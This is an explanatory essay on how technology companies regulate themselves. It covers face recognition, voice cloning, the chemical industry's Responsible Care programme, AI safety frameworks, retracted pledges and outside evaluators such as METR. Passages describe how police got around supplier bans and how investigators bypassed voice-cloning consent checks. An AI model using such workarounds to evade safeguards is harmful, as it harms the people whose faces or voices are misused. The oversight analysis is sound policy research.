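Microsoft's first reason was that researchers do not agree on what "emotions" are, and that the link between a facial expression and a feeling varies between situations, regions and groups of people. Its second was that customers could use the results to stereotype people or unfairly deny them services. The first reason explains why Microsoft did not simply vet customers to keep out those who would abuse the tool, as it did for face identification. The measurement would still be unreliable when an honest employer used it.

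Microsoft still uses the features for one purpose, describing the world to blind people through its Seeing AI app. Users choose to hear the descriptions, and a mistake is less likely to lead to someone losing a job. Microsoft also controls the whole product, so it does not have to trust a customer to stay within an approved use.

Microsoft's decision did not bind its competitors. Amazon's Rekognition continued to return estimates of emotion, gender and age range after Microsoft stopped, so customers who wanted them could switch supplier. In 2025, European law removed part of this market by banning emotion inference at work.

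### Whether police used face recognition less

Katie Kinsey of New York University's Policing Project says that some US agencies have used face recognition for more than 20 years, but that there are no good figures on how often they use it or what results (WUWM, *Tech policy expert weighs in on Milwaukee facial recognition tech debate*, 2026). Without a count from before June 2020, researchers cannot measure any fall in use after that date.

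The evidence that exists suggests that police easily found other ways to search. Milwaukee's police had no contract of their own, so they sent pictures to other agencies that did. They were doing this by late 2022 and disclosed it in 2025. They stopped in February 2026, a day after a public meeting where residents testified for more than three hours and members of the city's oversight commission discussed ordering a halt. Jannene (2026), in *Facing Pushback, MPD Halts Use of Facial Recognition Technology*, quotes one commissioner who had only just learned that the force was "borrowing" the technology. A supplier that bans one police department may not notice when another agency runs searches on that department's behalf.

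A case in St Louis raises doubts about whether Amazon's pause achieved even its own aim. After an assault in December 2020, an investigator submitted a blurry picture of a hooded and masked attacker to a regional system that searched more than 250,000 mug shots. The system returned several candidates, including Christopher Gatlin. Nothing else connected him with the crime. He spent about 17 months in jail, and prosecutors did not drop the charges until March 2024.

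In August 2026 Gatlin added Amazon's cloud company to his lawsuit, alleging that the system used Rekognition. Police ran the search at least six months after Amazon's pause began. In Biometric Update's *Amazon Rekognition faces scrutiny in false arrest lawsuit*, the company says that its terms prohibit such searches, but that it does not look at customers' content and so does not know what the police did. If Gatlin is right, Amazon's rule failed in the kind of case it was meant to prevent, and the company had no way of finding out. The software was only part of the problem, because an officer also encouraged the victim, who had a brain injury and a poor memory of the attack, to consider certain features when choosing from a photo line-up.

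The same article cites a Washington Post investigation of 23 police departments, which found that 15 had made at least one arrest after a software match without finding independent evidence against the suspect.

### Clearview AI and PimEyes

Much business remained for Clearview AI, a company with fewer scruples. By June 2020 it had decided to work only with government bodies, according to Consumer Reports. Its database held more than 60 billion images by 2026.

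US Customs and Border Protection started with small purchases of Clearview AI's face recognition for two border regions in 2025. Biometric Update's *CBP embeds Clearview AI into tactical targeting operations* reports that the agency ordered 15 licences for its intelligence staff in February 2026 for $225,000. The agency says in FedScoop's *CBP to strengthen ‘tactical targeting,’ ‘counter-network analysis’ with Clearview AI* that it takes no enforcement action based solely on Clearview's leads. A US Army special forces command also paid $15,000 per licence for five licences in 2025. It renewed them in 2026 with options that run to 2030, according to Biometric Update's *US Army renews Clearview AI facial recognition contract for special operations*.

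Amazon and Microsoft probably did not give up these sales. Rekognition compares faces with photographs that the customer supplies, while Clearview supplies the photographs itself. The Army justified buying without competition by stating that no other product met its needs. Neither buyer is a police department, so it is unclear whether the 2020 promises would have stopped Amazon or Microsoft from serving them. The contracts show that government demand grew in areas that no supplier's promise covered.

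Immigration and Customs Enforcement has spent far more on another supplier, BI2 Technologies. Its annual contract with the company rose from $4.6 million to over $25 million in 2026, according to FedScoop's *ICE to spend $25M on iris recognition technology*. The agency is buying handheld devices that combine iris, fingerprint and face recognition.

The website PimEyes offers a similar search to the general public. A user uploads a photograph of a face, and the site finds other pictures of the same person online. The company tells people to search only for themselves but has relied mostly on their honesty. In 2024 two Harvard students connected PimEyes to camera glasses and identified strangers in the street. They did this as a warning and did not publish their code. They used only products that anyone could buy, so Google's decision not to sell face recognition did not protect the people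 they identified.

### The Uber Eats courier

A company can also cause harm by supplying face recognition for a purpose that most reviewers would accept. Uber Eats uses it to check that the person making deliveries is the account holder.

Pa Edrissa Manjang, who is Black, began delivering for Uber Eats in Oxfordshire in November 2019. According to BBC News' *Payout for Uber Eats driver over face scan bias case*, the app did not regularly ask him for selfies at first, but these checks, which used Microsoft technology, became more frequent. In 2021 Uber Eats removed him from the platform, citing "continued mismatches" between his photographs. He said his appearance had not changed.

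Moss (2024), in *Uber Eats settles driver’s facial recognition discrimination claim*, reports that Manjang brought a claim for indirect race discrimination, harassment and victimisation in October 2021. Uber failed to have it thrown out. Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) and a couriers' union helped pay for the case. In March 2024, eight months before a 17-day hearing was due to start, the two sides settled for an undisclosed sum. By then Manjang had got his account back, but according to the EHRC's *Uber Eats courier wins payout with help of equality watchdog*, Uber Eats never fully explained why.

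BCLP's *UK HR Two Minute Monthly* (2024) notes that, because the case settled, no tribunal will now test whether the software was racially biased. Uber denies that Manjang lost his access because of automated checks and says that people review such decisions, according to The Independent's *Uber Eats driver wins payout over discriminatory facial recognition checks*. Microsoft had previously admitted that its face recognition worked less well for people from ethnic minorities, but this does not prove that it failed for that reason in Manjang's case.

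Microsoft did not yet require approval for face recognition in 2021, so its later vetting cannot be blamed for this case. Vetting would probably not have helped much if reviewers had looked only at the purpose, since preventing people from sharing accounts is legitimate. They would have needed to ask what happens to a courier after a failed check. As with the office door, even accurate software will reject a daily user several times a year, so repeated mismatches are poor evidence of fraud. Microsoft could approve such uses only if customers provide a second way to prove identity, a warning before removal and an appeal to a person who can restore the account. The EHRC's main complaint was that Manjang had no warning that he was losing his account and no effective way to challenge the decision.

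### Voice cloning with the speaker's consent

Face recognition companies cannot easily ask permission from everyone a camera sees. A voice cloning company has an easier task because it can require the speaker to take part. Microsoft built its Custom Neural Voice service around this. When the service became generally available to approved customers in February 2021, VentureBeat described the controls, which work roughly as follows:

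1. The customer applies, and Microsoft reviews the intended use.
2. The customer accepts a code of conduct and a contract that requires the speaker's consent.
3. The speaker records a statement that they understand the technology and know the customer is making a copy of their voice.
4. Software compares that statement with the recordings the customer wants to use for training. The customer can create the voice only if they match.
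5. The customer tells listeners that the voice is synthetic wherever this is not obvious.

The fourth step is the main protection against impersonation, because a fraudster who has only a politician's speeches or a stranger's videos will not have a recording of that person agreeing to the copy. Companies still used voice cloning commercially under these controls. AT&T made a Bugs Bunny voice from about 2,000 recorded phrases, and the language app Duolingo created voices for a cast of characters. Voice cloning was still on Microsoft's restricted list in July 2025.

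OpenAI was more cautious with Voice Engine, a tool it announced in March 2024 that could copy a voice from a 15-second sample. It offered the tool only to a small group of partners, who had to get the speaker's explicit consent and tell listeners that the voice was artificial, and who could not let their own users create voices. At the time, OpenAI had not decided whether to release the tool widely, and a year later it was still in limited preview.

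Other companies sold voice cloning openly. In 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, tried to copy the voices of eight politicians with six popular tools. It concluded that the tools were "wide-open to abuse in elections", according to OPB's *It’s quick and easy to clone famous politicians’ voices, despite safeguards* (2024). By then a political consultant had used a tool from ElevenLabs to imitate President Biden in calls that discouraged people in New Hampshire from voting.

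### The Consumer Reports test

In March 2025 the American non-profit Consumer Reports published a test of six voice cloning products. It chose free or cheap services with a range of safeguards. Its researchers then tried to copy an employee's voice from publicly available audio, as a scammer might. Brookman (2025), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, told a US Senate subcommittee about the results:

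| Product | Check on the speaker's consent | Name or email enough for an account? | Easy to clone from public audio? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | User's own declaration | No | Yes |
| Speechify | User's own declaration | Yes | Yes |
| PlayHT | User's own declaration | Yes | Yes |
| Lovo | User's own declaration | Yes | Yes |
| Descript | Speaker has to say a set phrase | Yes | No |
| Resemble AI | Speaker has to say a set phrase | No | No |

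Customers usually made the declaration by ticking a box to confirm that they had a legal right to copy the voice, which a criminal could do as easily as anyone else. The set phrase required by Descript and Resemble AI made misuse harder but did not prevent it. IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025) reports that investigators found ways around the checks at both companies, though the copy they got from Resemble AI was not convincing.

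Six products are too few to represent the market, and Consumer Reports picked them for their differences. Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* adds that the study relied partly on what companies said about themselves and that some companies did not respond. But the main finding does not depend on those responses, because the researchers made the voice clones themselves.

Consumer Reports recommended that companies confirm consent with a unique script, collect credit card details so that investigators can trace users, watermark the audio, and block phrases that scammers often use. It also suggested that companies supervise cloning rather than let customers do it alone. Microsoft already had a consent check, a review of each use, and a plan for watermarks four years earlier, so companies that skipped these steps cannot claim that nobody knew how to take them. They had a commercial reason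 to skip them, because every check turns away some customers with legitimate uses, such as narrating a video.

The amount of fraud the open tools cause is harder to establish. IT Brew cites a 2023 survey by the security company McAfee in which 25% of 7,000 people said they had experienced an AI voice scam or knew someone who had. Frightened victims cannot reliably tell a cloned voice from a good mimic over the phone, so the true figure could be quite different. Brookman argues that most scammers use commercial products instead of building their own. If so, consent checks across the whole industry could stop many of them, but a check at one company mostly sends them to another. Scammers could also download some voice models for free and run them without an account.

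### Where the law changed more

The largest withdrawal from face recognition, by Facebook, followed a lawsuit. Facebook had used the technology for years to suggest the names of people in photographs. Users in Illinois sued under the state's biometric privacy law, and in early 2021 a judge approved a $650 million settlement. That November Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, announced that it would shut the system down and delete the face data of more than a billion people. Meta cited public concern and unclear regulation, so the lawsuit may not have been the only cause. In 2024 the company agreed to pay Texas $1.4 billion over the same feature.

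Meta returned to face recognition in October 2024 with much narrower tools. One compares faces in suspected scam advertisements with the profile pictures of celebrities, and another helps people recover a stolen account. Both check a face against a particular person's picture, whereas the old system tried to recognise anyone who appeared in a user's photographs, including people who did not know that someone had uploaded their picture.

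A 2022 settlement under Illinois law also stopped Clearview from offering its database to most private companies across the United States, which no competitor's restraint could have done. Larger suppliers have had to take account of the law too. AWS's *Biometric Notice and Consent Terms* (2024) sets extra conditions for customers whose use of Rekognition falls under biometric laws, and names the Illinois act.

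But that act covers private organisations, so it did little about police. Some cities, starting with San Francisco, banned their own police from using face recognition. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that officers there and in Austin had got around the bans by asking neighbouring forces to run searches, much as police did in Milwaukee, which had no ban. Lawsuits over individual arrests have done more to change police practice. Detroit paid $300,000 to Robert Williams, whom its officers had wrongly arrested after a face recognition search. As part of the settlement, the police agreed not to arrest people or put them in a photo line-up based only on a face recognition match. A similar rule in St Louis might have kept Gatlin out of jail, whichever company's software the police had used.

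The law has done less about voice cloning so far. The Federal Communications Commission fined the consultant behind the Biden calls $6 million, but a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of criminal charges in 2025. Both cases were against the person who misused the tool. Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* argues that selling a product with minimal safeguards may itself break consumer protection law. In July 2025 a federal judge in New York let two voice actors pursue state law claims against Lovo, which they accuse of selling copies of their voices without permission. That case concerns voices the company itself allegedly copied. Relying on a tick-box for consent would become expensive for sellers only if people whose voices were cloned by customers could bring similar claims against them.

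## Whether companies keep their own rules

The record on face recognition covers only a few companies, and nobody had counted police searches before the 2020 promises. The evidence on the chemical industry is much better. US law requires chemical plants to report their toxic emissions whether or not their owners have signed a voluntary code, so researchers can compare the firms that signed with those that did not.

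### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Public opinion of the whole chemical industry fell, and in 1989 its main US trade association created Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. The programme's six codes listed more than 100 management practices, but each firm set its own targets, much as AI companies choose their own capability thresholds. Firms also graded their own progress, and in the first decade the association expelled no members for falling short.

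King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They first weighted each chemical by its toxicity. Let *e* be the pounds of a chemical that a plant released in a year, and *R* the smallest accidental spill of it, in pounds, that the plant must report. The plant's total over 246 chemicals is:

*E* = Σ (*e* / *R*)

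A pound of arsenic therefore counts as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. King and Lenox then estimated *P*, the emissions they would expect from a plant of the same size in the same branch of the industry. The difference, *E* − *P*, measures how dirty a plant is for its size and branch.

Firms that joined polluted more for their type than firms that stayed out, and in the main analysis they also improved more slowly. In a stricter analysis that compared each firm with itself over time, the difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant, but few firms joined or left during the period, so that analysis had little data to draw on. The paper therefore presents harm from the programme as a tentative finding, and the programme's failure to speed up improvement as a firmer one. The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by almost half over the same years,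 so anyone who looked only at members would have seen progress and might have credited the programme.

Economists had predicted such problems. *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses three: bad performers may join to hide among good ones (adverse selection), members may adopt the code on paper without following it (moral hazard), and firms may benefit from the industry's better reputation without contributing to it (free riding).

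Later research on pollution was even less favourable. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) adjusted for the kinds of firms that choose to join. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants outside the programme.

The association began requiring independent certification in 2005, but *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) reports no discernible average effect on emissions at 821 plants.

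The programme may have done better on accidents, at least at first. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) cites evidence that members had fewer accidents between 1988 and 2001. The paper's own data, from 1995 to 2010, show no such benefit, and certification made no significant difference. The paper suggests that firms already had their own reasons to follow safety rules. An explosion wrecks the owner's plant, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. AI companies may likewise take more care to prevent theft of their models than to prevent harm to outsiders, such as a courier rejected by a customer's software.

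Campaigners also tested whether members kept their promise to make their policies public. In 1992, a public interest group telephoned 192 of the members' plants and asked nine questions about those policies. Li and colleagues report that 58% responded, and that 17% of those, about 19 plants, answered every question. When the group repeated the test in 1998, only a quarter of plants were willing and able to share the information.

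The US nuclear power industry has a better record. Its self-regulatory body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, could pass its findings to the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It did so twice, and in one case the Commission ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders", who are independent of the industry and able to see what each firm does. King adds in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that effective programmes usually have impartial checks and a forum for changing the rules. Certification gave Responsible Care an outside check, but such checks achieve little if firms face no penalty for failing them.

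### The arguments applied to AI

The best argument for self-regulation is that it can move faster than legislation. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview without waiting for legislators to learn what the model could do. Governments can also get promises from companies faster than they can pass laws. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that seven AI companies made commitments to the White House in July 2023. California's law on safety frameworks took effect two and a half years later.

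Companies also know their products better than officials do. California and the EU both wrote their rules around safety frameworks, a kind of document that companies had developed first. A company can also write a rule to fit one product, while a general AI statute is unlikely to be that specific. Microsoft, for example, required speakers to record their consent before a customer could clone their voice.

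Voluntary rules can also cover companies in several countries at once. After a summit in Seoul in 2024, companies based in the United States, Canada, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates all published frameworks, although no single legislature could have required them all to.

Six companies that made the Seoul commitment had not published a framework when Stelling and colleagues did their study. The Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither made the commitment nor published a framework.

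Commercial pressure affects even the companies that take part, and some wrote rules that take competitors into account. Meta's threshold applied only if its model would "uniquely" enable a threat, so it might not apply if a rival's model was equally dangerous. Google DeepMind's third framework allowed the company to consider how much risk a model added compared with competitors' models. If every company judges itself against the others, they can all lower their standards together without breaking their own rules.

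Companies also keep a lot of discretion. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps, including pausing development. If a company has promised only to consider a step, an outsider cannot show that it broke the promise.

The penalties for breaking a promise are usually small. Suppose that keeping it costs a company *c*, that outsiders would discover a breach with probability *p*, and that the company would then lose *L*. A company that cared only about money would keep the promise if:

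*p* × *L* > *c*

If keeping the promise delays a launch by a month at a cost of $50 million, and outsiders would discover one breach in five, then *L*, the company's loss if caught, has to exceed $250 million to deter a breach. California's maximum fine for a large developer that breaks its own framework is $1 million per violation, so nearly all the deterrent would have to come from customers, employees and investors who find out and care enough to leave. Many managers do care about safety for its own sake, and the less outsiders can see, the more depends on those managers.

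### Three studies of AI companies

Wang and colleagues checked whether companies had kept their commitments to the White House. Stelling and colleagues graded the text of safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers a wider range of practices and is now in its fourth edition.

| | White House commitments | Safety frameworks | AI Safety Index |
|---|---|---|---|
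| Graders | Wang and colleagues | Stelling and colleagues | Seven experts chosen by the Future of Life Institute |
| Published | August 2025 | December 2025, revised in 2026 | July 2026 |
| Companies | 16 | 12 | 9 |
| Evidence | Companies' own public statements to the end of 2024 | The frameworks alone | Public sources to 3 June 2026, and a survey that five companies answered |
| Method | 30 yes-or-no indicators | 65 weighted criteria, each scored from 0 to 100% | 37 indicators, with letter grades in six areas |
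| Highest | OpenAI, 83% | Anthropic, 34% | Anthropic, C+ |
| Middle | 53% (average) | 18% (median) | D− (median) |
| Lowest | Apple, 13% | Cohere, 8% | Mistral, F |

The White House commitments were vague, so Wang and colleagues turned each one into indicators. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 363 of 480 judgements, about 76%. The whole team then discussed the disagreements. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights from theft. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and none got full marks.

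Some high scores mean less than they seem to. The average for marking AI-generated audio and images was 92%, but half the companies got credit automatically because they did not make models that generate audio or images. The researchers also gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company did other things that worked against it. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children for its work with two child safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

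Stelling and colleagues took their criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their methods, so low scores were to be expected. But they also found that a company that matched the best of the twelve AI companies' frameworks on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest for governance, where the best provisions would earn 75% and the median company earned 20%. Boards, auditors and risk officers are familiar from banking, so AI companies can hardly blame this gap on a lack of know-how.

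The AI Safety Index is the only one of the three with much evidence about conduct, such as safety incidents, military work and results on safety benchmarks. Even so, the Future of Life Institute could not verify the companies' claims and had to assume that their official reports were true. The experts who graded the companies also chose how much weight to give each indicator. They gave their lowest grades for plans to control future systems that match or exceed human abilities, and no company did better than D+ there. The institute also has policy views of its own. One indicator records whether a company endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, so the grades partly reflect agreement with that position.

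### What the scores can show

Most of these scores measure what companies have written down, so a less reliable company can score higher. Suppose one company keeps 80% of its promises but publishes evidence for only half of those it keeps, while another keeps 50% and publishes evidence for all of those. On a scale like the one Wang and colleagues used, the first would score 40% and the second 50%. The companies that made the White House commitments had never promised to publish evidence for most of them, and some had security reasons not to.

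A company with a well-written framework can also behave badly. xAI committed in its framework to sharing test results, but released Grok 4 without a model card. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their method would overrate a company that writes detailed promises and then ignores them.

Different measures also give different rankings. Meta scored slightly above Google DeepMind for its framework, at 21% against 20%, but well below it in the AI Safety Index. Anthropic and OpenAI took the top two places in all three studies. They very likely disclose and promise more than their rivals, but the studies do not establish that their models do less harm.

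The scores are most useful for comparing versions of one company's text and for finding promises too vague to test. To learn whether companies keep their promises, researchers need something like the chemical industry's emissions reports, in which every firm must report the same facts in the same form. New laws on incident reporting may eventually provide this for AI, although they cover only the most serious events. Until then, outsiders can test companies directly, as with the telephone calls to chemical plants and Consumer Reports' attempt to clone an employee's voice.

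### Promises that companies changed

A company can follow all its current rules and still be unreliable if it rewrites them when they become inconvenient. Google dropped its pledges on weapons and surveillance in February 2025. Two of its executives, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, explained the change in a blog post. They wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together, including on national security. Human Rights Watch responded that the decision showed why voluntary principles cannot replace binding law.

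Google's reasons support working with the armed forces of democracies. They do much less to explain why it also dropped its surveillance pledge, which it could have kept while allowing military work. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also reversed earlier bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026.

In February 2026, Anthropic changed the central promise of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company had committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, even if that meant stopping alone. Version 3 removed the commitment to pause alone. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe.

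This argument has some force. When OpenAI delayed GPT-2, two groups of student researchers built their own versions within nine months. But every leading developer can make the same argument, and if they all accept it, none of them will stop. The old promise was valuable because it did not depend on what competitors did. However, even before the change, the policy allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival without equivalent protections was about to create the same danger.

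Members of the institute's review panel called the industry's retreat from such pledges a "moving goalpost", because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened theirs too. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have built a lasting replacement. Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of a pause, but only if well-resourced developers in several countries, including China, stop at the same time on terms that everyone can verify. Neither company has defined what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

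On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories accused Anthropic of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, and the organisers cited the February decision. According to The Next Web, the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The number and range of signatories show how much trust the company had lost, but they do not establish whether its models became more dangerous after the change.

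Anthropic at least announced its decision and defended it at length, while other companies weakened their rules with less explanation. Between February and August 2025, xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several commitments and dropped a promise that outside testers would check its safeguards. It also removed specific capability thresholds from its draft after releasing a model that exceeded the draft's limits for cyberattack. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold as AI that speeds up research to, for example, twice its 2020–2024 pace, but later changed this to "substantially accelerating" research from historical rates. A company should publish each change to its framework next to the old wording, with the reason, so that readers do not have to find the changes themselves.

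### A promise that cost money

At about the time it dropped its commitment to pause, Anthropic kept its limits on the use of its model for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The US Department of Defense demanded unrestricted use of the model, and Anthropic refused because of those limits and lost the contract. A company that did not mean what it had written could have signed, so the refusal is better evidence of commitment than any policy document.

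Anthropic lost one customer when it refused the Pentagon, whereas it could have lost its place among the leading developers if it had paused.

Anthropic kept the limit in negotiations, but could not necessarily tell how the military used its model. During the US campaign against Iran, reporters asked its chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the model's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. He acknowledged that he did not know how the military had used it, but maintained that the use "doesn't even violate our red lines" because a human had made the final decision. If that is right, the limit permits more than many readers of the policy would expect. Experts on the Future of Life Institute's panel criticised Anthropic's military work but still gave the company the highest overall grade.

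### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators mainly address the problem of secrecy, but they have often had too little access to do so. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper proposes three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level can only send the model requests and read its answers. Those at the middle level also see some of its internal activity and substantial information about it. Those at the highest level can examine the whole model and retrain it. Deeper access makes evaluators less likely to miss a dangerous ability, but it takes up the company's staff time and could leak its secrets.

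Evaluators also need the right to publish. In the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues studied, no company promised to let outsiders report independently and without suppression. Two agreements in autumn 2026 partly met this need, according to Anthropic's October update on independent evaluators and OpenAI's November account of its first embedded assessments.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
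| Evaluators | Six staff from the non-profit METR | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each group |
| Right to publish | Anthropic cannot veto reports | The groups publish independently |
| Company's powers | Can require narrow redactions | Can redact confidential information and request delays |

Anthropic compares its METR evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. But a bank cannot send its examiners away, and a regulator can act on what they find. METR works inside Anthropic only with the company's agreement, and it can only publish its findings. A company can withdraw voluntary access when it chooses, as the AI Security Institute's exclusion from testing Mythos 5.1 showed.

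In November 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the company had understated how much its progress was accelerating. In a separate assessment based on internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research.

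Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, arguing that it could help other developers speed up too. That concern is legitimate, but the redactions mean readers have to trust METR's judgement, as they previously had to trust Anthropic's. METR is the better one to trust because it does not sell the models.

Five days after that assessment appeared, Anthropic announced that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The company said it based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. METR's findings may have influenced the announcement, but Anthropic did not say so.

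A company could make its redactions easier to trust by letting the evaluators state, in words the company cannot edit, whether the redacted material supports their conclusions and whether they agreed to its removal. A second evaluator with the same access could then confirm their statement.

### Whistleblowers and shared standards

Employees can reveal what even an embedded evaluator misses, because they see decisions as colleagues make them. A former OpenAI researcher made public the allegation that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without approval. In the version of its policy that Stelling and colleagues graded, Anthropic let staff report breaches anonymously, promised to protect them from retaliation, and ruled out contracts that would stop them from raising safety concerns in public. Most of the other frameworks had few or no such provisions.

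A written whistleblowing policy does not guarantee protection. Reviewers for the AI Safety Index found Meta's policy reasonable, but thought the company undermined it by enforcing an agreement that barred someone from criticising the company. California's law gives safety staff at large developers some protection regardless of company policy. Whistleblowing also depends on someone risking their career, so it tends to expose serious breaches after they happen and is a poor way to catch routine neglect.

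Shared standards address vague promises and the pressure to match a less careful rival. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes guidance on safety frameworks, averaged 74% on the White House commitments, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. All six were among the first seven companies to sign the commitments, so the Forum may have had little to do with the difference. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reports that companies that signed the EU's code of practice tend to disclose slightly more, but the code may not be the reason.

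Companies have a more convincing record on commitments backed by technical standards. The eight companies that made audio or image models averaged 84% on the commitment to mark AI-generated content, the highest average for any commitment. Many of them used the same industry specification for labelling files, and six sat on the committee that steers it. Anyone can check whether a file carries the label, so this commitment is much easier to verify than a promise to act responsibly.

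Companies could write similar standards for restricted access. A standard could set the minimum checks on an applicant, the maximum lifetime of an access key, and the number of days an outside evaluator gets before a release. A rival that signed the standard would then gain less by vetting its customers carelessly.

Responsible Care had problems that an AI standard could repeat: its members helped to write the codes, competition law limited how far they could punish one another, and weak performers joined anyway. An AI standard is more likely to work if an independent body tests compliance, publishes the names of companies that fail and can refer serious cases to a regulator. Even then, it would not bind developers that never joined, unless governments or large customers refused to buy from them.
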